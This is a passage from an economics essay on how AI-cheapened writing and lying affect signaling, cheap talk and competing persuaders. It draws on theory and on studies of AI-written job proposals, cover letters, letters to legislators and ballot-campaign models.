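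AI might lower c where bigger lies take more work, as they can for a manager who falsifies accounts. If that work is the main cost of lying, the model predicts that AI will make claims more exaggerated but no less informative.

The last row, where c is 0, doesn't fit the pattern. Each extra unit of exaggeration gains the firm b at no cost, so the firm always wants to report a higher number. This escalation stops only if investors ignore reports altogether, which is called babbling. Yet if c were one millionth, reports would still resolve 80% of the uncertainty, as long as firms were willing to exaggerate by 800,000.

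A sender facing such losses would probably refuse to communicate if it could, as Bertomeu and Cheynel expect. If prospects have a standard deviation of 1, a report rarely moves investors' belief by more than 2, so a loss of 3.2 is more than nearly any firm could hope to gain. If silence were allowed, nearly all firms would stop reporting at around c = 0.1, long before c reached zero.

The result also assumes that investors have noticed the fall in c, the cost of lying. Suppose c falls from 1 to 0.01 and firms adjust at once, while investors go on subtracting 0.8 instead of 80. Their belief will then be about 63 too high. Bertomeu and Cheynel show that if each side keeps responding to the other, they reach the equilibrium whether readers start out believing everything or nothing. This does not show how long real readers would take, and senders can manipulate them in the meantime.

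### Lying without deceiving

If investors expect a firm to inflate a figure by 80 and subtract 80 to correct for it, the firm can add 80 and lie without deceiving anyone, but an honest figure would mislead them badly. *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel 2019) makes this distinction precise. Whether a message is a lie depends on its accepted meaning, and whether it deceives depends on how the audience interprets it. American securities law recognizes both. Regulators can penalize a material misstatement that no investor relied on, but damages at trial usually depend on whether the misstatement caused a loss.

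Bertomeu and Cheynel therefore add a deception cost, which rises with the square of the gap between what investors believe and what the firm believes. This cost gives the firm a reason to correct for the noise in the language. For example, a job applicant whose grades understate their ability might inflate the grades to give a more accurate impression, and a fine based on the grades alone would discourage that.

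When there is also a deception cost, lowering the cost of lying can make messages more informative. Suppose the firm knows its own prospects exactly, the deception cost has a weight of 1, and the other figures are as before. Cutting the cost of lying, c, from 1 to 0.01 then reduces investors' remaining uncertainty from 6.6% to almost nothing, but the firm exaggerates by about 100 and loses about 50. A regulator could get nearly full disclosure with a much smaller loss to the firm by penalizing deception very heavily and lying moderately. In this example the best value of c is 2, and the firm loses about 0.5.

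It is hard to see who would impose a penalty for deception on an anonymous account. Such a penalty requires either someone to establish what the audience believed or a sender who has to keep dealing with that audience.

### Running out of stronger claims

Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, shows that a limit on the highest possible claim, such as five stars in a review, prevents full revelation however costly lying is. Senders with low values exaggerate, but their claims still reveal those values. Senders with high values run out of stronger claims, so they all send the highest one.

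The table applies Kartik's formulas to an engineer who wants the council to spend 50 more than necessary and cannot report a need above 100. The parameter c is the weight on the squared size of the lie relative to the weight on the council's decision.

| Lying cost (c) | Needs the council can work out | Needs the engineer reports as 100 | Council's remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Below 63 | 63 and above | 5% |
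| 1 | Below 39 | 39 and above | 22% |
| 0.5 | Below 16 | 16 and above | 59% |
| 0.25 or less | None | All | 100% |

Without the ceiling, the council could work out every need in every row with c above zero. With the ceiling, the council learns steadily less as the cost of lying falls. The strongest claims become uninformative first, and babbling sets in before c reaches zero. Most persuasive writing seems closer to the case with a ceiling. Product ratings stop at five stars, and a fundraising email can't be more urgent than "final notice." The ballot campaign reaches its ceiling immediately, because "beneficial" is the strongest claim it can make.

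### Senders who differ in ways readers cannot see

Investors could subtract 80 because every firm exaggerated by the same amount. In *Muddled Information*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) study people who differ in the quality readers care about and in how easily they can game the signal. A high score might come from a good product or from a seller who buys fake reviews. As gaming gets easier, readers learn less from the score about the product and more about who is good at gaming.

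A second paper by the same economists, *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019), contains a simple version that shows the size of the effect. A seller's score is

score = true quality + m × β × gaming ability,

where m is how easy the score is to manipulate and β is how strongly readers respond to it. Suppose that quality and gaming ability vary equally across sellers and are unrelated. In equilibrium, the score explains 68% of the variation in quality when m is 1, 20% when m is 10 and about 5% when m is 100.

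If all sellers were equally good at gaming, the score would reveal quality perfectly at any value of m. How informative the score is depends on m multiplied by the ratio of the spread in gaming ability to the spread in quality. AI could make scores ten times easier to manipulate without making them less informative if it also narrowed the differences in gaming ability tenfold. A tool that every seller uses might come close to that, but one that only unscrupulous sellers use would widen the differences.

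A platform can recover some of the lost information by responding less to the score than seems justified. At m = 1, readers who make the best use of the scores they see respond with a β of 0.68. A search engine that commits to 0.59 gives sellers less reason to cheat, and its average squared error falls from 32% of the variance in quality to 29%. Competing readers can't easily do this, because each would gain by giving the score its full weight.

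Gaming does not always make a signal worse. *Stakes and Signals* compares similar Brazilian students who took the same test either as a low-stakes school assessment or as an entrance exam for top universities. The gap between rich and poor students was wider on the entrance exam, as it would be if wealthier families paid for preparation, yet the scores predicted college outcomes better. In that case, whatever the higher stakes added to the scores was also relevant to doing well in college, whereas fake reviews of a blender are unrelated to its quality.

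Kartik and colleagues show that when some readers take claims literally, a sender exaggerates to influence them. Readers who expect the exaggeration still work out the truth, but those who take the claims literally are misled.

### More honesty than the theory predicts

In laboratory experiments, people tell the truth more often than cheap-talk theory predicts, and receivers believe them more. Kartik notes that experiments often find this "overcommunication" and cites a 2006 study by Cai and Wang as an example. *Information Asymmetry and Deception* describes work by Sánchez-Pagés and Vorsatz on why most participants told the truth when their incentives favored lying. They found that one group preferred to be truthful and another cared only about money. In Gneezy's experiments, people considered the harm a lie would do to the other person, but gave it less weight as their own gain grew.

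A dislike of lying works like any other deterrent to lying, and the theory suggests that even a mild dislike can keep messages informative. But if only some senders dislike lying and readers can't tell which, messages become muddled in the way Frankel and Kartik describe. The dislike might also weaken when a language model writes the lie and the sender only presses a button.

Fréchette and colleagues found no overcommunication when they let senders say anything and rarely held them to their plans. Those senders always wanted the same guess and had fifteen rounds of practice. Either fact might explain why the result differs from those of other experiments, and both make these senders a better model of a professional campaign than participants who hesitate to lie.

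## Costly signals that AI makes easy to imitate

Voters can learn something from a leaflet whose claims they cannot check if good leaflets are harder to produce for campaigns that voters should reject. For example, a campaign with local support may find volunteers to write and edit its leaflets, while a campaign without support has to pay for the work. The economist Michael Spence analyzed such signals in 1973, using education as the example. In his model, a degree can identify able workers even if the courses teach them nothing. Honest senders bear the cost of such a signal too, unlike a lying cost, which falls only on senders who lie.

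### How a letter can identify a strong applicant

Suppose some job applicants are strong and others weak, and the employer sees only their cover letters. Any applicant gains 10 if the employer thinks they are strong instead of weak. Each unit of quality in a letter takes time and effort worth 2 to a weak applicant and 1 to a strong applicant.

If the employer treats everyone whose letter reaches quality 5 as strong, a weak applicant has to spend 10 to gain 10, and doesn't bother. A strong applicant spends 5 and comes out 5 ahead. Economists call this a separating equilibrium, because the two kinds of applicant send different letters and the employer can tell them apart. A standard below 5 would fail, because weak applicants would gain by meeting it.

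Now suppose AI cuts the cost per unit to 0.5 for weak applicants and 0.4 for strong ones. A letter of quality 5 costs a weak applicant only 2.5, so the employer has to raise the standard to 20, which costs a strong applicant 8. The letters are four times as good, but the employer learns the same thing as before, and a strong applicant gains 2 instead of 5.

| Cost per unit, weak | Cost per unit, strong | Quality needed | Cost to a strong applicant | Strong applicant's net gain |
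|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 50 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 20 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 20 | 10 | 0 |

A strong applicant always pays 10 times the ratio of a strong applicant's writing cost to a weak applicant's. In the second row, AI makes writing ten times cheaper for everyone, and nobody's payoff changes. In the last row, writing costs both kinds the same, and strong applicants gain nothing by proving their strength. Payoffs therefore depend on the ratio of the two costs, not their level.

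This conclusion holds only if letters can always get better. If no letter can exceed quality 10, the level of costs matters as well. At the costs in the second row, the best possible letter would cost a weak applicant only 2, so everyone would send it and the employer would learn nothing from it.

Strong applicants might even prefer that outcome. If half of all applicants are strong and nobody writes a letter, the employer values each one at 5, which is better for a strong applicant than the net gain of 2 in the third row. But no applicant can stop writing letters while the others continue, because the employer would assume that an applicant without a good letter is weak.

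### When a better letter proves nothing

How AI companies charge for their tools also affects what employers learn. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) models a provider that charges a membership fee and a price for use, and an employer who cannot see which applicants used the tool.

Suppose half of the applicants are strong and the membership fee is 3. Each unit of quality then costs a weak member 0.5 and a strong member 0.4, compared with 2 and 1 when writing by hand. Weak applicants save 1.5 per unit by using the tool, so membership is worth the fee for any letter of quality 2 or more. Strong applicants save only 0.6 per unit, so membership is worth the fee for them only at quality 5 or more.

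In this case, everyone sends a letter of quality 2, which economists call pooling. Weak applicants use the tool at a total cost of 4, strong applicants write by hand at a cost of 2, and the employer values them all at 5. The employer has no reason to take a letter of quality 3 as a sign of strength, because raising the quality from 2 to 3 costs a strong applicant 1 and a weak applicant only 0.5. Improving on quality 2 costs a strong applicant less than a weak one only if the new letter's quality is above 20. A letter that good would cost a strong applicant more than 11, and recognition is worth only 10.

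Vaccari shows that competition between providers of the same tool can remove the membership fee and bring the price of use down to the cost of computing, so that employers can again infer ability from letters. If the unit costs of 0.5 and 0.4 already reflect that price, the example returns to the third row of the table, where a strong applicant gains 2 and a weak one gains nothing. They gained 3 and 1 under pooling, so competition gives the employer better information but leaves each applicant worse off by 1. Competition may also fail to develop, because a second company that expects price competition may decide that it could never recover the cost of developing a tool. The monopolist would then remain free to set prices that produce pooling.

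Even when letters reveal ability, a provider can profit from making its tool more helpful to weak applicants who never buy it. The improvement makes imitation easier, so strong applicants have to write better letters and buy more help with them. Vaccari constructs a case in which a better tool raises the letter quality strong applicants need by 17% and leaves society worse off, although the employer could identify every applicant's ability both before and after the change.

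Employers could respond with tests that AI helps with less, such as supervised work trials. Enough trials would let employers identify strong applicants without letters, but a smaller increase can backfire. In one of Vaccari's examples, 95% of applicants are strong and there are no trials at first. The provider sells its help to strong applicants, and the employer can identify them from their letters. A rule then requires the employer to offer trials 90% as long as would be needed to deter imitation without letters. Strong applicants now need so little from their letters that the provider earns more by helping weak applicants match them, and the employer can no longer tell the two apart. An employer who foresaw this would not choose to pay for the extra trials, so the danger comes from requirements that others impose.

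### Buying the signal outright

Ability is fixed in Vaccari's model, but early work often builds skill as well as demonstrating it. *AI and the Market for Signals* (Cetemen and Ozdenoren, 2026) studies workers who can buy AI output by the token and submit it as their own, and compares three sets of rules.

If workers can neither buy nor sell output, as before AI, employers learn everyone's ability, but workers put in more effort than they would if employers already knew it. If workers can buy AI output, there is still an equilibrium in which employers learn everyone's ability. When tokens are cheap, the weakest workers buy their whole submission. The strongest buy nothing, and unless tokens are very cheap they work harder than before, because purchases by the workers below them raise the standard they have to beat. If workers can also sell output on the side and AI is abundant, the signal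 stops depending on effort, and workers invest too little in skill.

A signal that anyone can buy at the same price still separates workers because pay rises with the signal at exactly the token price, so no buyer gains by purchasing a little more or less. This resembles the last row of the table, where strong applicants can still prove their strength but gain nothing from it. Cetemen and Ozdenoren also find equilibria in which buyers of different ability pool. They give reasons for focusing on the separating equilibrium, but pooling seems at least as plausible in practice, since buyers separate only because they are indifferent.

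Who benefits depends on whether anyone wants the output for its own sake. A student essay has no value once it is graded, and in the separating equilibrium no student gains from being able to buy one. Any gain to society goes to the AI industry. If the output is valuable in itself and tokens are cheap, everyone can gain. A form letter to a politician is closer to the essay, because it has little value apart from what it signals.

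### What happened to tailored applications

On Freelancer.com, employers post small jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a short written proposal. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs posted there between January 2021 and July 2024. They examined whether employers had used the proposals as a signal, and whether employers stopped doing so when language models arrived.

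A language model scored proposals on nine questions, giving 0, 1 or 2 points for each. Five questions covered tailoring, such as whether the applicant had read the details of the post and understood the goal. The other four covered general qualities, such as clear English and relevant experience. The tailoring questions counted double, and a proposal that was at least 96% identical to another by the same applicant got no points on them. In a test on a small sample, the model's scores matched a human reader's at least as closely as two human readers' scores matched each other.

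Before ChatGPT, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved an applicant's chances as much as cutting the price by $25.67, when the average bid was about $149. Employers had good reason to value these proposals, because applicants who spent longer wrote more tailored ones and, if hired, were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. The effort was small, since more than three-quarters of the applications that Galdin and Silbert could time took under two minutes. Employers placed no detectable value on general qualities such as good English.

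By spring 2024, the same improvement in score was worth $14.85. The website had introduced its own AI writing tool in April 2023, and proposals written with it averaged 11.9 points out of 18, compared with 5.2 for all proposals before ChatGPT. Applicants who spent longer with the tool got lower scores. Time spent still predicted a five-star result, but the score no longer did.

The standard deviation of the proposals' scores rose from 3.0 to 4.6, so employers saw more variation among proposals, but it no longer reflected effort. This is close to what Frankel and Kartik's theory predicts when senders differ in how easily they can game a signal.

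Employers still paid 58% of the old premium for tailored proposals, which is harder to explain. If tailoring no longer predicts good work, an employer who understood the change would pay nothing extra for it. Perhaps tailored proposals indicated something that star ratings miss, such as whether the applicant is easy to work with. Otherwise, employers had not lowered the premium enough.

### A simulated market without written signals

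Galdin and Silbert's results about which workers lose out come from a simulation. They fitted a version of Spence's model to the data from before ChatGPT, inferring each applicant's ability from their price and effort. They then calculated what would happen if proposals carried no information and nothing else changed.

In the simulated market, employers hire workers from the top fifth of the ability range 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. Employers can't judge ability well from other information, because the characteristics they can see, such as reputation on the site, explain only about 3% of its variation. Able workers also tend to have higher costs, which puts them at a disadvantage when applicants compete mainly on price. Average wages fall by 5% and workers' total surplus by 4%. Employers are better off by less than 1%, because lower wages more than make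 up for weaker hires.

Nobody has observed such a market. Real proposals kept some of their influence, and real employers can look for other evidence. Galdin suggests live tests, or hiring someone for the first 10% of a job before offering the rest, in the Tuck School of Business's *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* The simulation therefore describes the loss from removing one signal before anyone finds a substitute.

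### Employers who could not see who used AI

In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied the introduction of Freelancer.com's writing tool, using data on more than five million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs between January and September 2023. Only applicants on the more expensive membership plans could use the tool. Employers could not see an applicant's plan or whether the applicant had used the tool. Cui and colleagues measured tailoring by how much the distinctive words in a letter overlapped with those in the job post.

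Using the tool raised tailoring by 1.3 standard deviations. Applicants who had previously written the least tailored letters gained the most, which narrowed the gap between weak and strong writers, as in the third row of the table. Applicants sent more than three-quarters of the letters within a minute of clicking the button.

Employers reacted within the first month. The link between tailoring and callbacks (an employer contacting the applicant) weakened by 52%, and the link between tailoring and job offers disappeared. The callback link weakened by 70% for letters written with the tool and by 36% for the rest, although some of those applicants may have used ChatGPT. Applicants who still wrote their own letters therefore lost part of the benefit of tailoring, because employers could not reliably tell their work from the tool's.

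Employers gave 22% more weight to an applicant's reputation score when deciding whom to contact. Cui and colleagues found no change in the share of jobs filled or completed, or in wages, during the five months they could observe. The shift in Galdin and Silbert's simulation could still have occurred, since employers can fill the same number of jobs with less able people. But the findings suggest that a market with good records of past work can keep functioning after losing much of one signal. Cui and colleagues warn that first-time job seekers and college applicants, who lack such records, may fare worse.

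Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues (2026), in *Labor Market Signals*, ran two experiments on cover letters. In one, job seekers wrote letters with or without a language model, and recruiters rated them without knowing which were which. Access to a model improved the letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but did not lead to more interview invitations. The improvements were mostly in standardized passages that have little influence on recruiters. In the other, recruiters who learned that applicants had used language models placed more value on good letters written by people. This second experiment was an online study with recruiters from Prolific (Abbas Nejad, 2024, *Cover Letter Evaluations and LLMs*), so it is weaker evidence about real hiring than the Freelancer.com data.

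The recruiters in Abbas Nejad and colleagues' study knew about the AI use, which real employers usually don't. A reader who can identify a letter written by a person can reward its author. Without that information, the reader has to give everyone's letter less weight, as employers on Freelancer.com did.

### Letters to officials, reviews and public comments

A letter to a legislator can also be a costly signal, but unlike a job application, it separates people by how much they care, since writing takes most of them about the same effort. Suppose that being heard on an issue is worth an hour's work to a concerned citizen and five minutes' work to an indifferent one. Only concerned citizens will write if a letter takes half an hour, but indifferent ones will write too if it takes one minute.

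The amount of effort a letter takes matters in this case, because a legislator's staff may count each letter once, however good it is. Concerned citizens can't restore the signal by writing a letter twenty times better, so they have to do something that AI has not made easier, such as attending a meeting. The signal changes even more if one organization sends thousands of letters under different names, because the number of letters then reflects its budget and willingness to deceive.

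In 2020, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether legislators would treat machine-written letters differently from human ones. Students wrote letters from the left and the right on gun control, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes. GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading model, generated hundreds more from these examples. Kreps and Kriner sent about 35,000 emails to 7,200 state legislators. They reported for Brookings that response rates to the two kinds of letter differed by only 2% overall, and not at all on three of the six issues.

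The experiment is now mainly of historical interest because it took place two years before ChatGPT, when legislators had little reason to suspect that a machine had written an email. They were like the voter who has not noticed that harmful measures now come with analyses too. The result shows that AI letters could pass as human in 2020, but not how much weight legislators give to letters now that they know about AI. A reply is also a weak measure of influence, because an office can answer a letter and still ignore it. *The Second Order Effects of LLMs and Generative AI on Political Communication* (Schiff, Schiff and Dietrich, 2025) sets out to study the period since, including how awareness of AI-written messages affects political attitudes and behavior.

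When a government agency invites public comments on a proposed rule, the number of comments indicates how many people care about it. That number becomes less reliable when AI lets people produce comments with little effort. The comments may also contain facts or arguments that the agency had missed, and a fact the agency can check is just as useful when a machine wrote the comment. AI therefore does less harm to an agency that reads comments for their content than to one that counts them.

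Product reviews take little effort to write even without AI, so the writing was never much of a barrier to fake ones. If a website accepts reviews only from confirmed buyers, the main cost of a fake review is the purchase, which AI does not reduce. Letters of recommendation have a similar protection. An article in Knowledge at Wharton argues that they keep their value when AI helps write them, because the recommender's reputation is at stake.

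Readers of political messages may take much longer than employers did to stop trusting a signal that has become uninformative. Employers on Freelancer.com had money at stake, saw dozens of applications side by side and could find out how well the worker they chose performed. Experience also seems to have helped, since the link between tailoring and callbacks fell by 51% among employers who had hired on the site shortly before the tool arrived and by 29% among the others. A legislator rarely finds out which letters were sincere, and a voter who approves a harmful measure may never trace the mistake to a leaflet. When these readers do stop trusting the signal, they may have nothing like a reputation score to use instead.

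## Competition between opposed persuaders

A voter who no longer trusts a campaign's leaflets can still listen to the campaign's opponents. Courts, media-ownership rules and free-speech law rest partly on the idea that rival persuaders reveal facts that any one of them would hide. Economic theory gives some support to the hope that the two sides will still correct each other when AI lets both write for almost nothing. Whether they do depends more on evidence and lying than on the cost of writing.

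### When rivalry cannot reduce what people learn

*Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) models several senders who simultaneously choose what evidence to produce. None of them knows the facts beforehand, and evidence costs nothing. The results are public, and the receiver reads all of them. The outcome is the set of beliefs the receiver might end up with and how likely each one is.

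The main condition, called Blackwell-connectedness, is that whatever studies the others have produced, each sender alone can add enough to reach any more informative outcome that all of them could reach together. The condition holds if each drug company can run as many independent trials of a drug as it likes. If its rivals have run three trials, a company that wants the public to see five can run two more. The condition fails if each company can run at most ten, because two companies could produce twenty trials between them and neither could do so alone.

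The theorem compares competition with collusion, in which the senders choose the outcome that maximizes their combined payoff. If there are at least two senders, the collusive outcome can never be more informative than an equilibrium, whatever the senders want, if and only if the situation is Blackwell-connected. (The theorem assumes that there is only one collusive outcome and that senders do not randomize.)

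One direction of the proof shows that colluding senders would not reveal more than they do in equilibrium. If they did, collusion would give them a higher total payoff, so at least one of them would prefer it. But that sender could add the missing evidence alone, and would already have done so in equilibrium.

Senders can add evidence but cannot remove it. The receiver is assumed to be a Bayesian who reads everything, so useless messages do not reduce what she learns, and a sender who wants her to know less can do no better than stay silent. Gentzkow and Kamenica point out that this assumption rules out hiding other senders' evidence among useless messages.

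The theorem does not guarantee that competition serves the receiver better than collusion, because some outcomes cannot be ranked by informativeness. In those cases, rivals may reveal something that matters less to the receiver than what colluding senders would have revealed. When senders take turns, each may also withhold information for fear of what the others would reveal in reply.

### Two drug companies that stay silent

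Gentzkow and Kamenica also give an example in which competition leaves people worse informed. Two companies each sell a drug that has a 20% chance of working well for any patient. Half the patients always buy whichever drug looks better. The other half buy it only if it has more than a 50% chance of working well for them. Each company can either reveal nothing or let every patient learn whether its drug works for them. The table gives the share of patients who buy from company 1, then the share who buy from company 2.

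| | Company 2 reveals nothing | Company 2 reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Company 1 reveals nothing | 25%, 25% | 40%, 20% |
| Company 1 reveals | 20%, 40% | 34%, 34% |

Each company sells more by revealing nothing, whatever the other does, so both stay silent and sell to half of the patients. If they colluded, both would reveal, and they would sell to 68%. The situation is not Blackwell-connected, because neither company can test the other's drug. If they could, each would publish the other's failures, and full revelation would be an equilibrium.

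More rivals can help the receiver even when each sender has evidence only about itself. Au and Kawai (2020), in *Competitive Information Disclosure by Multiple Senders*, study senders who compete to have the receiver choose their proposal and who can make their evidence as vague as they like. Each sender reveals more as the number of rivals grows, approaching full disclosure. Suppose a funder must choose one project, and each has a 30% chance of being good. With two applicants, the funder never becomes more than 60% confident that a project is good. With three, that confidence can reach 90%. With four, a good project has a 40% chance of being proven good beyond doubt, and with ten, a 97% chance. These applicants have real evidence, so ten applicants who can each produce only a well-written proposal would not have the same effect.

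### The ballot measure with an opponent

Acting alone, the ballot campaign won approval for 60 of every 100 measures by publishing a study that passed all 30 beneficial measures and 30 of the harmful ones. Suppose it now faces an opponent who wants the voter to reject every measure and can also commission any study. *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016) solves this problem with the same numbers for a prosecutor and a defense attorney.

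The campaign's study left the voter exactly undecided about the 60 measures that passed, and the opponent can exploit this. If the opponent publishes proof that one of the 30 beneficial measures is beneficial, only 29 of the other 59, or 49%, are beneficial. The voter then rejects those 59, which cuts approvals from 60 to 1. The campaign can reply by proving that one of the 30 harmful measures is harmful. Half of the remaining 58 are then beneficial, so the voter approves them all.

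The two sides can keep adding evidence as long as the voter is uncertain about any measure. The opponent gains by adding evidence when the voter is about to approve, and the campaign gains by adding it when the voter is about to reject. Only full revelation leaves neither side with anything to add, so it is the only equilibrium. Approval falls from 60% to 30%, and the share of right decisions rises from 70% to 100%. If the opponent had acted alone, it would have published nothing, and the voter would have rejected every measure.

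The opponent's reply in this example depends on knowing exactly which measures the campaign's study passed, and Gentzkow and Kamenica allow each sender to tie its study to the others' results. In *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, Ravindran and Cui (2020) consider directly opposed senders whose studies have independent errors. They show that even without this link, every equilibrium still reveals the truth if there are only two possible states, such as beneficial and harmful, and the senders care at all about what the receiver believes.

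Competing persuaders may not reveal everything if their interests are not directly opposed. Gentzkow and Kamenica describe a trial in which the only open question is whether the CIA obtained a terrorist's confession through torture. The two lawyers disagree about the verdict, but neither wants terrorist groups to learn what to train for. If that shared concern is strong enough, the evidence can leave the judge only 75% sure that torture was or was not used. In another example, two companies advertise competing products. Buyers learn whether one product is better than the other, but they may not learn whether both are good or both are bad, because neither company wants to say that both are bad.

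### Cheap prose and costly evidence

The first premise to test against mass AI messaging is that each side can produce any evidence it wants. A language model lets the opponent answer every leaflet, but if the opponent has no study to cite, its answer is cheap talk and approval stays at 60%. AI gives the voter full revelation only if it also helps the opponent find evidence, for example by searching contracts or reanalyzing data.

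The two sides also need to be equally able. Gentzkow and Kamenica's example is a food company that uses genetically modified ingredients and a rival that doesn't. If either could settle the safety question alone, the first company would. If each can find out only a limited amount, the first does all the research it can and the second does none, so the public learns less than if the two colluded.

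A weak opponent may not help the voter at all. Suppose that when a measure is harmful, the opponent can prove it only some of the time, and everyone knows how often. When no proof appears, the voter takes this as weak evidence that the measure is harmless, so the campaign can persuade the voter with a less demanding study.

| Harmful measures the opponent exposes | Harmful measures the campaign's study passes | Measures approved | Right decisions |
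|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 43% | 60% | 70% |
| 25% | 57% | 60% | 70% |
| 50% | 86% | 60% | 70% |
| 57% | 100% | 60% | 70% |
| 80% | 100% | 44% | 86% |
| 100% | 100% | 30% | 100% |

If an AI research tool doubled the opponent's success rate from 25% to 50%, the voter would decide no better than before, because the campaign would make its study just enough less rigorous to offset the tool. At 57%, the campaign needs no study at all, since the opponent's silence is enough to persuade the voter. The voter benefits only above that rate. The example assumes that the campaign knows how good its opponent is and that the opponent can only expose harm. A campaign that didn't know its opponent had improved would lose votes immediately.

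When evidence is costly, one side's evidence can discourage the other from providing its own. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2017) study this effect in *Investment in Concealable Information by Biased Experts*. Suppose the campaign knows that a measure is beneficial, and its payoff rises in proportion to the voter's belief that it is. Proof would raise that belief from 30% to 100%, a gain of 70 points. Now suppose the opponent commissions an analysis that comes out favorable for 80% of beneficial measures and 20% of harmful ones. Because the campaign knows the measure is beneficial, it expects this analysis alone to raise the voter's belief to 52% on average. Its own proof would then add only about 48 points, so the campaign won't provide it if doing so costs the equivalent of 60 points. Kartik and his coauthors find that a decision-maker can be better off consulting one biased expert than two, even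 if the two have opposite biases.

AI weakens this discouragement when the main expense is writing up and presenting evidence the sender already has. It has less effect when the main expense is a survey or a laboratory test.

### Reading, checking and starting beliefs

The theorem also requires the receiver to read everything. A sender who cannot remove a rival's study can still surround it with a thousand irrelevant posts, and a receiver with limited attention may never reach it. Senders who can produce posts at almost no cost can therefore reduce what such a receiver learns from their rivals, which the theorem assumes they cannot do.

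The third premise is that the receiver can trust the results. When it holds, opposed senders who know the facts can reveal the truth without commitment or freely available studies. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) considers senders who can hide facts but cannot falsify them. If, whatever the truth is, some sender wants it known, the receiver learns it. In the ballot example, the campaign proves its case when the measure is beneficial and the opponent does so when it is harmful, so the voter doesn't need to work out what either side's silence means.

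Gentzkow and Kamenica also assume that senders and receivers start with the same beliefs. In the ballot example, the two sides would still reveal everything even if they and the voter started with different beliefs. A campaign facing certain rejection gains from any evidence that might change the voter's mind, however unlikely it thinks success is, and so does an opponent facing certain approval. A campaign that is confident in its case also has less reason to be vague. If it thinks that 90% of its measures are beneficial, it expects its best study to win approval 94% of the time and full disclosure to win it 90% of the time. If it shared the voter's 30% prior, it would expect 60% and 30%.

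A harder problem arises when people disagree about what the evidence means. The voter in the model knows how often each study produces each result. But if rival campaigns can explain the same facts differently, revealing those facts may not settle the question.

### When both sides can lie

Voters cannot check many of the claims in a ballot campaign, but lying may still be costly for those who make them. *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (Sanesi and Vaccari, 2026) models such claims. A measure's benefit can take any value on a scale, and the voter wants to approve the measure if that value is above zero. Two sources know the true value, one leaning towards approval and the other towards rejection. Each can misreport it, at a cost that rises with the size of the lie.

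Sanesi and Vaccari find that adding a second source improves the voter's decisions if lying is costly enough for that source. The second source then doesn't lie, but its presence still limits how far the first can mislead the voter. In their main worked case, where the two sources have equal and opposite biases, the voter's decisions improve if lying costs the second source at least as much as it costs the first.

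Their theorems do not cover a fall in the cost of lying for both sides at once, but their symmetric case shows what would happen. Suppose the benefits of measures follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The campaign gains from the approval of any measure whose benefit is above −1, and gains more the higher the benefit. The opponent gains from the rejection of any measure whose benefit is below 1, and gains more the lower the benefit. A lie of size z costs either side kz².

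With the campaign as the only source and k equal to 1, the campaign claims a benefit of 0.39 for every measure whose true benefit is between −0.39 and 0.39, and the voter approves them all. For a measure with a true benefit of −0.39, approval raises the campaign's payoff by 0.61, and claiming 0.39, a lie of 0.78, lowers its payoff by 0.78², or 0.61. The campaign doesn't lie about worse measures because the lie would lower its payoff by more than approval would raise it. The voter wrongly approves the measures between −0.39 and 0, which are 15% of the total.

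With both sources, the voter adds the two reports and approves if the sum is zero or more. Both sources tell the truth about measures outside the range from −0.39 to 0.39. Within that range, each source sometimes tells the truth and sometimes exaggerates by an unpredictable amount. The contest resembles an auction in which the losing bidder also pays, and the truth gives one side a head start. The next table shows how often the voter decides wrongly as lying gets cheaper for both sources.

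| Cost of lying (k) | Wrong decisions, one source | Wrong decisions, two sources |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6% | 2% |
| 1 | 15% | 6% |
| 0.1 | 28% | 10% |
| 0.01 | 33% | 13% |
| Almost 0 | 34% | 14% |
| 0 | 34% | 34% |

As the cost of lying falls, the voter makes more mistakes with either one source or two, but the advantage of having a second source grows from 4 percentage points to about 20. The sources exaggerate roughly three times as much for each tenfold fall in k. They also tell the truth about fewer measures, and eventually only about those on which they agree.

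Competition still works when lying costs very little because the side with the better case has more to gain. For a measure at 0.5, approval is worth 1.5 to the campaign and rejection is worth only 0.5 to the opponent, so the campaign is willing to spend more on exaggeration. When lying is free, spending no longer shows who has more at stake. Each side recommends what it wants, they disagree on 68% of measures, and the voter has to guess.

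Many political campaigns care about winning whatever the facts are. Suppose winning is worth 1 to each side however good the measure is, and consider a clearly good measure with a benefit of 1. The voter never rejects it when k is 1, but rejects it 11% of the time when k is 0.1 and 37% of the time when k is 0.01. As k approaches zero, the chance of rejection approaches 50% for this measure and any other. In that limit, a single unopposed campaign would get every measure approved, which is also wrong half the time. So when both sides can lie easily, opposition protects the voter only if the campaigns care to some extent about the truth.

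### Skepticism as a substitute for an opponent

These figures depend on how the voter treats claims from a single source. The model with one source has many equilibria, and the table uses the least informative one, following Sanesi and Vaccari's selection rule. Sanesi and Vaccari show that a sufficiently skeptical voter learns more from one biased source than from two opposed ones.

If k is 1, for example, the voter could approve only measures for which the campaign claims a benefit of at least 1. For a measure whose true benefit is zero, approval is worth 1 to the campaign and claiming a benefit of 1 costs it 1, so it won't exaggerate about measures with benefits below zero. It will exaggerate about measures with benefits between 0 and 1, but the voter wants to approve those anyway, so the voter makes no mistakes.

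When lying gets cheaper, the voter has to demand bigger claims. The required claim is about 3.2 when k is 0.1 and 10 when k is 0.01. If there is a ceiling on claims, this strategy eventually stops working. It also doesn't work if the voter hasn't noticed that lying has become cheaper. A voter who still demanded a claim of 1 when k had fallen to 0.01 would approve almost every measure the campaign wanted.

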